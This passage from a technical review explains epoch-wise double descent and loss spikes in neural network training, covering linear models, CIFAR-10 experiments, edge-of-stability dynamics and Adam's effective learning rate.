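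In Pezeshki and colleagues' main example, the strong features are 100 times the size of the weak ones. They say the model learns the strong features 100 times faster, but in their formulas training time is multiplied by the square of the scale, so the difference is 10,000-fold. They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, and averaged 50 runs. As they weakened the weight decay, overfitting appeared and then double descent, as in the linear model. The match is only qualitative, because the linear model predicts squared error and they measured the network's classification error.

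A result from physics suggests that double descent can occur without artificially corrupted labels outside toy models too. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes large networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. Their test loss showed epoch-wise double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The paper proposes that this happens because imbalance changes how fast the networks learn individual features. However, the comparison doesn't isolate imbalance, because the unbalanced set had 7 million events and the balanced one had 800,000.

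### Slow features must be worth learning

For error to fall a second time, learning the slow features must improve predictions by more than the noise they bring in worsens them. In Heckel and Yilmaz's example, this happens because the slow feature has a large coefficient. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, built a linear model in which coefficients have the same average size in every direction. If noise affected all directions equally, the slow ones would have the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, and learning them late in training would increase the error. Stephenson and Lee therefore added noise only to the fast directions.

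Their features all have the same true scale, and the differences in learning speed come from which examples happen to be in the training set. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the training examples vary a lot and slowly along directions in which they vary little. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variation, so learning speeds differ widely. This is also the interpolation threshold for a linear model, and double descent appears only near it because of the slow directions it creates.

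Stephenson and Lee find that the test error just falls when there is little noise. Above one noise threshold, double descent appears and the test error is lowest at the end of training. Above a higher threshold, the second descent still happens but doesn't get below the first minimum, so it is better to stop early. The model's weak point is that they add the noise by hand to whichever directions vary most in the training set. Random labelling mistakes aren't tied to directions in this way, and Stephenson and Lee leave open which kind of noise best describes a deep network trained on wrong labels.

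### What a second layer changes

In all these linear models, a feature's scale determines how fast gradient descent learns it. Olmin and Lindsten (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* that this changes with two layers of weights. Their network multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, so its output is still linear in the input. But each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix, so the training dynamics are nonlinear.

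They choose starting weights that let each direction in the data evolve separately. The network's overall weight in one direction is z = ab, where a belongs to the first layer and b to the second. Two properties of the training data control how it changes. λ is the variance of the input in that direction (the s² of the earlier formula), and c is a singular value of the input–output covariance matrix, which measures how strongly that direction of the input varies together with the output. For infinitely small steps,

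dz/dt = √(γ² + 4η²z²) · (c − λz)

Here η combines the learning rates of the two layers, and γ measures the imbalance between the layers, which stays constant during training. Whatever the value of γ, z ends up at c/λ. If the first layer doesn't train, η is zero and z approaches its final value at the rate |γ|λ, as in ordinary linear regression. If both layers train and are perfectly balanced, γ is zero and the rate is 2ηc.

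A balanced two-layer network therefore first learns whatever varies most strongly with the output, even if a different part of the input has more variance. In the worked example, c without noise is s²θ, which is 1.5 for the fast feature and 0.225 for the slow one. Linear regression learns them at speeds that differ by a factor of 44, while in a balanced two-layer network the factor would be about 7. In simulations with ten weights, Olmin and Lindsten found that a large difference in c could produce double descent when both layers trained, but not when only one did. Large differences in λ could produce it in both cases.

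The second layer also changes the shape of each error curve. When z starts close to zero in a balanced network, the factor under the square root is tiny, so learning is very slow at first and then accelerates. Double descent can therefore also occur when the network makes little progress on one feature until after another has started to overfit. With one layer, learning is fastest at the start and then slows, so double descent requires the fast feature's overfitting to start levelling off while the slow feature is still improving.

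Olmin and Lindsten turn this into a condition that any double descent in their model must satisfy. For two features in a one-layer model that start at zero, it is

ln(2/ρ_fast) ≤ (λ_fast/λ_slow) · ln(1/ρ_slow)

where ρ is the fraction of the final weight that comes from fitting noise. The noise-averaged curves in the worked example have the same form, with ρ = 0.47 for both features, so the variances must differ by a factor of at least 1.92. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The variant with a slow feature of scale 0.5 satisfies it easily, with a factor of 4, and still has only one minimum.

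These results hold for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, also starts from a continuous-time limit and attributes epoch-wise double descent to variables that change at two very different speeds. But he describes it as a rise and fall in training error, whereas in the usual experiments training error falls while test error rises. His explanation therefore works only if training error can rise, which it can't under exact gradient flow on that same error.

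### A nonlinear network, with the second descent missing

Martin, Biroli and Bach (January 2026) extended this kind of analysis to a nonlinear network in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron outputs the square of a weighted sum of its inputs, and it learns from a teacher network of the same type. Its width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples grows with d².

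In simulations by Martin and colleagues, test error fell and then rose during training, even without label noise, and noise made the effect stronger. So smooth training can also overfit in a nonlinear network. But they do not report a second descent over training time. They find double descent when they train each network to convergence and vary the number of examples. Their equations for the end of training closely match the simulated curves, including the peak near the interpolation threshold.

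They say they could not determine exactly when double descent occurs. It was absent at low noise levels, and they suspect that the noise needed depends on the regularisation strength. They propose looking for the answer in a simpler equation that approximates the network's training. The derivation relies on methods from statistical physics and on assumptions about late training that they have checked numerically but not proved. Their work doesn't show that different learning speeds produce a full epoch-wise double descent in a nonlinear network, so that question remains open.

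### The dispute over effective complexity

Heckel and Yilmaz argue that the epoch-wise peak in test error has a different cause from the model-wise peak and can occur in a model too small to fit its training data. They reject Nakkiran's explanation that test error peaks as a network's effective model complexity grows past the interpolation threshold.

Their linear example supports them. The model has two weights, so it can fit at most two noisy examples exactly, however long it trains. It trains on 100 examples, so its effective complexity stays far below the threshold. Under the hypothesis, any increase in complexity there should lower test error, but the error rises between steps 16 and 76. The example shows that double descent can occur without crossing the threshold, though it doesn't formally refute the hypothesis, which Nakkiran and colleagues restricted to neural networks trained on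 natural data.

Heckel and Yilmaz also measured bias and variance in a deep network. In theoretical accounts of model-wise double descent, variance rises to a peak near the threshold and falls again in larger models. If longer training had the same effect as a larger model, variance should also peak during the run. In their five-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, variance grew throughout training, as it does in the linear formula. (One sentence in their appendix swaps bias and variance, but the plot's caption and the main text agree that variance grew.)

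The measured bias is harder to reconcile with their own theory. It fell, rose and fell again, but in the linear formula every bias term shrinks at every step, so the total must too. The measurement is therefore evidence against applying the model-wise explanation to training time, but it doesn't confirm that the network behaves like a sum of independent linear features.

Stephenson and Lee trained a network as usual, but at each measurement they replaced its last layer with an approximation to the fully trained one. Double descent disappeared, even though the procedure still passed the point at which it could fit the training set. They say this is, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the hypothesis. That goes too far, because the hypothesis allows a peak near that point but doesn't require one. For the same reason, their observation that double descent requires a minimum amount of noise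 doesn't contradict the hypothesis either.

Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, concerns the intuition behind the threshold. Like Belkin's group, Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit from having many perfect fits available, and they add that SGD finds one that absorbs the noise harmlessly. Shah accepts that this could explain what happens as models grow, but he doesn't see how it could explain a change over time in a single network. Gradient descent would first have to memorise the noise harmfully and then rearrange the weights to memorise it harmlessly, which he finds implausible but doesn't rule out.

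Shah considers whether regularisation might cause the rearrangement. Regularisation applies from the first step, so something would have to delay its effect until the network has fitted the data. Perhaps the loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily that it outweighs regularisation early in training. Shah replies that a network can escape those penalties almost immediately by predicting how common each class is, which gives an average loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3, on ten balanced classes. He also points out that in a simple ReLU network without bias terms, weight decay acting alone multiplies all the weights by the same factor. This rescales the outputs but leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it could not lower classification error. In any case, Nakkiran's main runs used no weight decay. But Shah's argument doesn't rule out every form of rearrangement, because cross-entropy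 keeps changing the weights after the network has classified every training example correctly.

Different feature speeds answer the objection because they don't require the network to choose between interpolators. In the worked example, the fast feature never recovers from fitting noise. Its contribution stays at 2.0 from about step 150 onwards, and the second descent comes entirely from the slow feature. This fits with what Gamba's group saw in large convolutional networks, which kept giving wrong labels around the mislabelled images while their overall test error improved. In the noise-free version with correlated features, the fast weight does recover, because it had been compensating for a feature the model hadn't learned yet. It returns to its correct value once the model has learned that feature. So plain gradient descent can make the kind of correction that Shah finds implausible,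 at least when the fast weight was fitting unlearned signal rather than wrong labels.

The two accounts may also be closer than the two papers suggest. Pezeshki and colleagues say they see no counterpart to the interpolation threshold in epoch-wise double descent. But their formula for Q contains a factor that measures how badly the fast features overfit. As the student finishes learning those features, this factor approaches α/(1 − α) when α, the number of examples per fast feature, is below 1, and 1/(α − 1) when α is above 1. Both expressions grow without bound as α approaches 1, where there are as many fast features as examples. So the mid-training peak can reflect an interpolation threshold for the features the model has learned so far, rather than for the whole model.

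Neither account yet explains the timing in deep networks. In Nakkiran's experiments, the peak moved with the point at which a network fits its training data, but the feature-speed theory doesn't require this. With squared loss, learning stops once the model fits every example exactly, so the linear models must have their second descent before that point. Deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy can keep improving afterwards, but the linear formulas don't describe that stage.

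An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing how fast a network learns different features without changing when it fits the training set. If the peak moved or disappeared, learning speeds would be the better explanation. None of these studies was designed to do this, and *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, from October 2026, still describes both accounts side by side.

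## What makes the peak grow, shrink or vanish in deep networks?

Researchers can make the epoch-wise peak in a deep network grow or vanish by changing the labels, images, step sizes, weight decay or optimiser, which lets them test what causes it. But the peak may also vanish simply because the altered network never memorises its wrong labels, so its test error never rises. Interpreting each result therefore requires knowing whether the network still fitted its training set. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

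### How many wrong labels it takes

In 2021, Stephenson and Lee repeated Nakkiran's experiment with ResNet18 and SGD, mislabelling 0 to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained networks of several widths k and averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise level. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. In the standard network (k = 64) and a wider one (k = 92), a small bump in test error appeared at 2.5% noise and became a clear peak at higher noise levels. Networks with k = 4 or k = 32 showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

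The best time to stop training also depended on the noise level. In the standard network, test error was lowest at the end of training for noise between 2.5% and 5%, and in the wider network this range extended to 7.5%. At 10% noise, the first minimum was lower than the final error in both networks. Their linear model shows the same switch as noise increases, but some of the Nakkiran group's runs at 10% noise ended with test error below the first minimum, so the switch must depend on more than the amount of noise.

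The 2.5% threshold is uncertain. The bump there was about as big as the random jitter in test error, so a smaller bump at 1% would be hard to see. The peak might have a true threshold, or it might shrink smoothly until it can't be distinguished from the jitter. The threshold is not universal either, since the particle-collision networks from 2025 showed double descent with unbalanced classes and no artificially corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10, the link with label noise has held up. In 2026, Chou and colleagues also found that the peak disappeared when they removed the wrong labels.

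Stephenson and Lee changed the label noise but kept the training recipe the same, so the step size alone cannot explain the peak. Wrong labels could still cause an instability indirectly, by making the training loss more sharply curved. The experiment favours the structural reading but doesn't rule out this indirect effect.

### Taking the fine detail out of the images

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Principal component analysis describes the images using new directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The largest components are mostly broad patches of light and colour, and the smallest are fine detail. Stephenson and Lee discarded the smaller components of the training images and trained ResNet18 on what was left.

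Discarding more components weakened double descent, which disappeared when 100 or fewer were left. Those 100 components account for 90% of the variation in the images. The network could still fit the modified training set, so a failure to memorise doesn't explain the result. However, the network classified test images less accurately.

Stephenson and Lee's explanation is that the discarded components were slow to learn but informative. If a deep network, like a linear model, learns the directions with the least variation last, then learning these directions brings the error back down.

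The two-feature example from the previous section shows what this predicts. If the slow feature is missing from the inputs, its contribution to the error stays at 2.25 for the whole run. The excess risk falls from 4.50 to 3.31, then climbs to 4.25 and stays there. As in the ResNet, the second descent disappears and the predictions are worse. The error still rises, however, so the curve looks like ordinary overfitting. Stephenson and Lee treat the loss of double descent as one effect and don't discuss whether the rise remained after the second descent disappeared.

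The result is hard to explain by optimisation instability. In a linear model, the largest step size at which gradient descent stays stable depends only on the largest component, which Stephenson and Lee did not change, so discarding the small ones doesn't make training more stable. The connection is looser in a deep network, but there is still no obvious reason why blurring the images would make training more stable.

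The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of the slow-feature account. Stephenson and Lee trained on blurred images and tested on ordinary ones, so the mismatch may explain some of the lost accuracy. They discarded only the smallest components, and discarding equally informative large ones for comparison would show whether slowness is what matters. They also had to assume that a deep network learns the components in roughly the same order as a linear model. They point out that very wide networks behave almost linearly, but add that the network's design and starting weights can change the order. The noise level is also uncertain, because it is 10% in their text and 20% in the plot's caption.

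### Changing the speed of the last layers

In 2020, Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak by changing the step sizes of particular layers, without changing the data. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The network showed the usual double descent when all layers had the same step size, but the peak disappeared when only the final layer had a smaller one. The lowest test error during the run also improved, so early stopping gave a better network, though they show this gain only in a plot and don't quantify it. In ResNet-18, they removed the peak by using smaller steps for the later half of the layers.

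They used the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each training prediction changes when each weight changes, to identify the final layer as the fast one. Near its starting weights, a network behaves roughly like a linear model, so the fraction of a pattern still unlearned after t steps is about (1 − ησ²)^t, where η is the learning rate and σ is the matching singular value of the Jacobian. The large singular values belonged mostly to the final layer, so it should learn much faster than the convolutional layers. For ResNet-18, they hypothesised that some layers learn faster than others and took the disappearance of the peak as support, which is weaker evidence than the Jacobian analysis.

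Memorising wrong labels cannot fully explain the peak, because it also appeared in a two-layer simulation on noise-free data. Making the second layer's steps 80 times smaller than the first layer's removed the peak there too, and lowered the error.

These results fit the theory that the peak arises because parts of a network learn at different speeds, but optimisation instability could also explain them. A network learns quickly in directions with a large singular value σ, but the loss also curves steeply in those directions (with squared error, the curvature for the linearised network is σ²). Smaller steps in the final layer therefore slow its learning and make it less likely to overshoot.

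Two further comparisons would separate these effects. The first is the earlier test of shrinking every step equally and training for longer. The second is to leave the final layer's step size unchanged and raise the others, which is how Heckel and Yilmaz aligned the two features in their linear example. Their deep-network comparison used only equal step sizes and slower late layers.

Stephenson and Lee removed the peak by swapping in a fully trained last layer. This is almost the opposite of slowing that layer down, since it amounts to speeding it up as far as possible. With label noise of up to 40%, the swap gave lower test error than standard training whenever some labels were wrong, and about the same error when none were. Swapping the layer didn't affect the training run, so even at the peak the earlier layers must have held features good enough to avoid it.

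The two groups also disagree about which part of a network learns slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz think the last layer learns too fast for the others, while Stephenson and Lee suspect that the early layers settle quickly and the last one keeps learning. Their networks and step sizes differed, so each group could be right about its own case.

A simpler explanation may be that the swapped layer removed the peak by memorising less, rather than by finishing its training early. Stephenson and Lee calculated the new last layer for a heavily smoothed version of the labels, in which the given class is only slightly more probable than the rest, so the calculation is nearly a least-squares fit. The standard ResNet18 passes 512 features to its last layer, and a least-squares fit of 512 features to 50,000 images cannot memorise many individual mistakes unless the features already encode them.

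### Weight decay

Weight decay can also remove the peak. In *Regularization-wise double descent*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) removed it in the same five-layer network with 20% label noise by tuning the strength of the weight decay. Combining weight decay with early stopping gave a much lower test error than either did alone. The removal of the peak fits with Pezeshki's ResNet18 runs, in which weaker decay brought out double descent.

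The linear model shows why the strength needs tuning. Weight decay of strength λ adds ½λw² to the loss for each weight w. If training runs to the end, a feature with scale s, true coefficient θ and signal A = s²θ² contributes

V(λ) = Aq² + v(1 − q)², where q = λ/(s² + λ)

This is the same parabola as for early stopping, except that q depends on the decay strength λ instead of the number of steps. Weak decay corresponds to long training. The best decay strength for a feature is λ = v/θ². In the two-feature example with v = 2, this is 0.89 for the fast feature and 0.02 for the slow one.

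With a weight decay of λ = 0.89 on both features, the fast feature stops at its best point instead of overfitting, so the excess risk falls steadily to 3.20 with no peak. But the model learns only about 2.5% of the slow feature's coefficient. Stopping at step 670 without weight decay gave a lower excess risk, 3.06. Giving each feature its own best λ would reduce the excess risk to 2.12, the same as with the ideal step sizes.

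A single λ for all features can also produce double descent as λ itself varies. As λ decreases, the excess risk of the fully trained two-feature model falls to 3.19, rises to 3.29, falls to 2.98 and then rises towards 4.00. Yilmaz and Heckel found this kind of double descent in the five-layer network and in ResNet-18, both with 20% label noise. In each network, two very different decay strengths gave similarly low errors, with a peak between them. The five-layer network showed a smaller peak on CIFAR-100 with no added noise. Changing the decay strength can therefore move a network into a peak as well as out of one. Dropout, by contrast, gave a U-shaped error curve in the five-layer network, with the lowest error at a dropout rate of 40%.

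Weight decay is less useful than the image experiment as evidence about the cause, because strong decay can prevent a network from memorising its wrong labels and does not necessarily make training more stable. In networks with normalisation layers, decay can destabilise training, because smaller weights make each step larger in relative terms.

### When the optimiser never fits the noise

A different optimiser can remove the peak even when the original optimiser was stable. Liu and Flanigan (2023) found such a case in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*. They studied the model-wise peak in two-layer networks and in random-feature models, which train only the second of two layers. They added no label noise and used no weight decay or early stopping.

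With the default training of SGD in batches of 32 for 1,000 epochs, the random-feature models showed a clear peak where the number of features equalled the number of examples. The peak shrank or vanished with a lower learning rate, fast learning-rate decay, large batches or unnormalised inputs. In each case, the training loss at that threshold had stayed higher. Training with these slower settings for about ten times as many iterations brought the peak back. For low learning rates and large batches, the curves then exactly matched those from the faster settings.

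Batch size matters mostly because it sets the number of updates per epoch. With 500 examples, batches of 32 give 16 updates per epoch, while a single batch of all the examples gives one. After the same number of epochs, the large-batch model has therefore had less training.

Gradient descent is also slowest at the threshold, where the numbers of features and examples are equal, because the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, is largest there. The largest singular value limits the step size and the smallest sets the rate of progress in the slowest direction, so fitting that direction takes roughly κ² steps, or about a million if κ is 1,000. The directions that take longest to fit are also the ones that need huge coefficients, so a run that ends before fitting them never develops the coefficients that cause the peak.

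A model can reach perfect training accuracy well before it gets this far. Near the threshold, Liu and Flanigan's models classified every training example correctly after about 50 epochs, but the peak took more than 200 epochs to appear. It was still growing at epoch 1,000, while the training loss kept falling.

Liu and Flanigan also fitted some models by Cholesky decomposition. This method solves the equations for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) directly, without a learning rate or steps that could overshoot. The error at the threshold came close to that of random guessing, while SGD gave only a mild peak in the same comparison. If instability caused this peak, better optimisation should have reduced it instead of making it worse.

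Liu and Flanigan conclude that model-wise double descent occurs if and only if the optimiser finds a minimum with sufficiently low loss. Their evidence supports this for the model-wise peak in small models, but it doesn't directly explain the mid-training rise in a deep network, which may have a different cause. It does show that a peak can depend heavily on the optimiser even when training is stable.

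Random-feature models can show a peak even with clean labels, whereas Stephenson and Lee's networks needed noisy ones. This is because a small set of random features cannot express the true rule for classifying images, and the part it cannot express acts like noise. A ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels leaves much less of the rule unexplained.

### When the steps are too large

Steps that are too large can also keep a network from fitting its training set, and this does involve instability. Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, studied this in networks with batch normalisation. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalisation layer doesn't change the network's output, so only the direction of the weight vector θ matters. How fast this direction turns depends on the effective learning rate,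 η/‖θ‖². Weight decay can therefore destabilise such a network by shrinking ‖θ‖, which raises the effective learning rate.

Kodryan's group kept the effective learning rate constant by freezing the last layer and rescaling the remaining weights to a fixed length after every step. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs at rates from 0.0000001 to 5. At low rates, the training loss fell to nearly zero. At medium rates, it stopped falling and fluctuated around a fixed level, which was higher for higher rates. At the highest rates, the network did no better than guessing.

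A toy function has the same three regimes:

F = α₁x₁²/(x₁² + y₁²) + α₂x₂²/(x₂² + y₂²) + α₃x₃²/(x₃² + y₃²)

The lowest value of F is 0, and multiplying any pair (x, y) by a constant leaves F unchanged. Gradient descent reaches the minimum only if the effective learning rate is below 1/(α₁ + α₂ + α₃). With α = 1, 2 and 4, this limit is 1/7, or about 0.143. At a rate of 0.1, F goes to 0. At 0.2, F settles at around ½(7 − 1/0.2) = 1, however long training continues. At 0.5, the movement is close to a random walk.

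In the real networks, Kodryan and colleagues found that sharpness and the average length of the gradient over batches followed the same pattern, with both highest at the boundary between runs that converged and runs that got stuck. They suggest that a network has to pass through a zone of high sharpness to reach a low training loss, and that it can only do so with small enough steps. In ordinary training of a ResNet-18 at a constant learning rate, with momentum and weight decay, runs with rates below 0.01 got through this zone and runs with higher rates did not.

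They also found that a peak in gradient length accompanied the peak in test error in epoch-wise double descent, and that label noise made it much more noticeable. This is the most direct link between sharpness and double descent in any of these experiments, but it doesn't show that overshooting raises the test error. In the runs that converged, training loss kept falling, with no sign of instability.

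Memorisation could plausibly cause both peaks. While a network is learning to give different labels to similar images, those images pull its weights in conflicting directions, so the gradients from individual batches are large. Once it has fitted the labels confidently, cross-entropy gradients shrink towards zero. Gradient size would rise and fall with memorisation even if no training step overshot.

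A network that bounces around above the sharp zone never reaches a low training loss, so it should never fit all its wrong labels or reach a second descent that depends on fitting them. Instability would then prevent the full double-descent curve from forming. When Kodryan's group lowered the effective learning rate of such a network far enough, the network converged, which suggests how a cut in the learning rate can trigger memorisation.

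They also compared the converging runs at equal training loss instead of equal time, because smaller steps make slower progress. The runs with larger steps had smaller gradients and lower test error. If overshooting were raising test error, smaller steps should have lowered it. However, these runs used clean labels, so they are evidence about how step size affects generalisation, not about the mid-training peak.

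## How does an optimiser produce sudden spikes?

An optimiser produces a spike when its steps keep overshooting along a steeply curved direction until the loss jumps, and the overshooting then stops by itself. Simple arithmetic explains the overshooting, but the recovery is harder to explain and works differently in gradient descent, Adam and SGD.

### Either side of the stability limit

In the earlier one-weight example, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so with η = 0.1 the loss shrinks only if the curvature λ is below 2/η = 20. If λ is 19, the multiplier is −0.9. The weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands a little closer, and after 50 steps the loss is about 38,000 times smaller. If λ is 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps the loss is about 14,000 times larger.

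A network's loss need not rise as soon as its sharpness passes 2/η, because the weights are still making progress in other directions. One step of gradient descent changes the loss by roughly

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. This is positive only if the curvature along the gradient, gᵀHg/‖g‖², exceeds 2/η. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, saw the difference in a small network that they trained to fit a sum of two sine waves. With gradient descent, the loss went on falling after the sharpness had passed 2/η, and it spiked only when the curvature along the gradient passed 2/η too.

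Once gradient descent on the full training set starts to diverge, it never recovers unless the curvature or the step size changes. A spike that recovers therefore requires either such a change or random error in the gradients.

### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks often train at this limit, which they called the edge of stability. When they computed each gradient from the whole training set and kept the learning rate fixed, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. The training loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches.

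Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains why the curvature ends up near this particular value. If d is one step of gradient descent and r is the average curvature along it, giving more weight to the start of the step, the loss changes by exactly −½‖d‖²(2/η − r). Adding up all the steps gives

average r = 2/η − 2(L_start − L_end)/E

where E is the sum of the squared step lengths, and longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only so far, so if the weights keep moving, E grows and the average curvature has to approach 2/η. Suppose that η is 0.5 and the loss falls by 1 in total. The average curvature is 2 if E is 1, and 3.98 if E is 100. In Litman's three-layer network, trained at this learning rate, the sharpness did settle near 4. The argument has no force when E stays small, as it does with a very small learning rate, so a run can finish without ever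 reaching the edge.

Alex Damian and colleagues explained why such a run doesn't simply diverge. They called the mechanism self-stabilisation, and a toy loss with two weights shows how it works:

L = ½sx² − cs

Here x is the position across a valley, s sets how steeply the valley curves, and c is a small positive constant. The slope of the loss with respect to s is ½x² − c. While x is tiny, each step raises s by about ηc, so the valley gets narrower. Once s passes 2/η, x bounces from side to side, a little further each time. When x² exceeds 2c, the slope changes sign and each step lowers s instead. The valley widens, the bouncing dies down, and s starts to rise again. In a real network, bouncing along the sharpest direction has the same effect, because the gradients on the two sides of the valley nearly cancel and the remainder includes a push towards lower curvature.

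However, the sharpness doesn't stay exactly at 2/η. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network with 13 optimisers at several learning rates. With plain gradient descent, the median sharpness during this phase ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times 2/η, and it was higher at higher learning rates. With AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of a running sum of squared gradients, the rescaled sharpness reached 21 times its supposed limit. Lee and Lee attribute this to updates that don't point entirely along the sharpest direction. They propose a ratio based on the curvature along the actual update instead, and its median stayed close to or below 1. This ratio is below 1 exactly when a step lowers the training loss, so the result partly restates that most steps lower the loss. Still, their measurements show that sharpness above 2/η is weak evidence that a spike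 is coming.

Training at the edge also affects which examples a network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split the run into two copies when the sharpness first reached 2/η. One copy continued unchanged. The other halved its learning rate, which doubled the limit and took it off the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit. With squared-error loss, the copy at the edge fitted mislabelled and artificially distorted images faster, but typical ones more slowly. With cross-entropy, it fitted only the mislabelled images faster.

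This suggests that instability could contribute to the mid-training rise by speeding up the memorisation of wrong labels. But only 50 of the 10,000 training labels (0.5%) were wrong, far below the 2.5% at which Stephenson and Lee first saw a bump in test error, and the effect weakened with more classes. The obvious next step, which none of these studies took, would be to split a run in the same way on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and see whether the peak moves.

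### Why the first crossing causes a spike

Self-stabilisation begins late because it depends on x², which is negligible until the bouncing is large. If the sharpness is 5% above its limit, the bouncing grows by 10% per step and takes about 121 steps to go from 0.00001 to 1. The sharpness can keep rising during those steps. By the time the correction starts, the bouncing is growing fast, and the loss jumps.

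Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, turned this picture into equations for the midpoint, direction and size of the bouncing. The size grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. The midpoint follows the average of the gradients on the two sides. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the equations tracked the loss and sharpness of gradient descent in several kinds of network, including the overshoot when the sharpness first passes 2/η.

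The equations allow the step size to change without moving the stability limit, 2/η. In ordinary gradient descent, lowering the learning rate shrinks the steps but also raises the limit. Marion kept η at 0.02 in the stability limit but divided each movement of the midpoint into eight smaller ones. The spike at the first crossing shrank, while the sharpness still returned to 2/η in the same way. Marion concludes that the spike is an artefact of taking large steps, and that self-stabilisation doesn't require the spike. When the bouncing becomes large, the midpoint has to turn sharply, and a single large step overshoots the turn.

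Larger initial bouncing also reduced the spike. In the example above, growth from a starting size of 0.001 takes about 72 steps instead of 121, so the correction begins sooner. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the sharpest direction might stabilise large training runs.

The evidence is on a very small scale. Marion tested the finer steps on a three-layer network with 400 images from four classes, computing every gradient on the full training set and using a single random seed. The equations don't cover SGD or Adam. The method also needs much more computation, with eight substeps taking about 24 times as much as one ordinary step.

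### How Adam's step size gets out of hand

Adam can produce loss spikes even when the curvature is constant. Bai and colleagues ran it on the loss ½θ², where gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. At learning rates much smaller than 2, Adam's loss fell steadily for a while and then rose sharply.

The cause is v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which it updates by the rule

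v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constant β₂ sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average. Adam divides each step by √v, so its effective learning rate is η/√v. As the weight approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, v shrinks after them, and the effective learning rate rises. In these runs, the loss spiked whenever η/√v reached about 38, whatever the value of η. This matches the theoretical stability limit. Adam also averages the gradients themselves, with a constant β₁ = 0.9, which raises the limit from 2 to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38.

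Crossing the limit causes a spike, rather than the small oscillations seen at the edge of stability, because v reacts too slowly. The update rule raises v only when g² exceeds v. After gradients have shrunk for a long time, v still mostly reflects older, larger ones, and the current gradient might be a hundred times smaller than √v. The gradient must then grow a hundredfold before v stops falling. Until then, the effective learning rate keeps rising, although it is already too high.

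In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the effective learning rate passed the limit at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. At that rate of decay, the effective learning rate rose by roughly another 37% over those 63 steps. The gradients then became large enough to raise v, which shrank the steps, and the loss recovered. When Bai's group set β₂ to 0.5 and β₁ to 0.6, v followed the gradients closely, and the run settled into small oscillations with no spike.

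Lowering the learning rate only delays this problem. With η ten times smaller, √v has to fall to a value ten times smaller before η/√v reaches 38. At β₂ = 0.99, √v can fall by at most 0.5% per step, so this takes at least about 460 more steps. Bai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified Adam with β₁ = 0, that a learning rate decaying as a power of the step number (with an exponent below 1) can't keep the run stable forever if β₂ is close enough to 1. The average v can decay exponentially, which is eventually faster than any such schedule.

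Rounding error is another possible cause, because the loss gets extremely small before some of these spikes. One test used a learning rate of 0.001 and raised ε, the constant that Adam adds to √v, to 0.001, so the effective learning rate could not exceed 1. Adam converged without spiking, to a loss as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰, where rounding should have been at least as much of a problem. This rules out rounding as the cause in the one-weight example, but it is weaker evidence about large models, which usually train with low-precision arithmetic.

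The same sequence appears in networks. Bai's group trained a two-layer network on 200 examples, and the curvature after Adam's rescaling passed its limit at epoch 179. The loss spiked at epoch 184, when the rescaled curvature along the gradient also passed the limit. The ordinary sharpness had levelled off long before. When the group repeated the run and raised ε to 0.1 at epoch 184, the spike disappeared. The two runs had the same weights and data up to that point, so this is strong evidence that the effective step size caused the spike.

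They then tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one with 10 million weights, v was multiplied by almost exactly β₂ at each step before each of seven spikes. All seven occurred when the rescaled curvature along the gradient stayed above its limit for three steps in a row. Calculating that curvature at a given step requires the next step, so it is more useful for detecting spikes than for predicting them. In a model with 187 million weights, lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes rarer.

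Knowing what triggers a spike isn't enough to predict its effect on test loss. In transformers trained on 1,800 short sequences, Bai and colleagues found spikes that all came with the same crossing of the stability limit but had different effects. Some made no lasting difference, some were followed by a drop in test loss, and after others test loss stopped improving. In the worst case, neither training nor test loss recovered.

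### Spikes from heavy-tailed data

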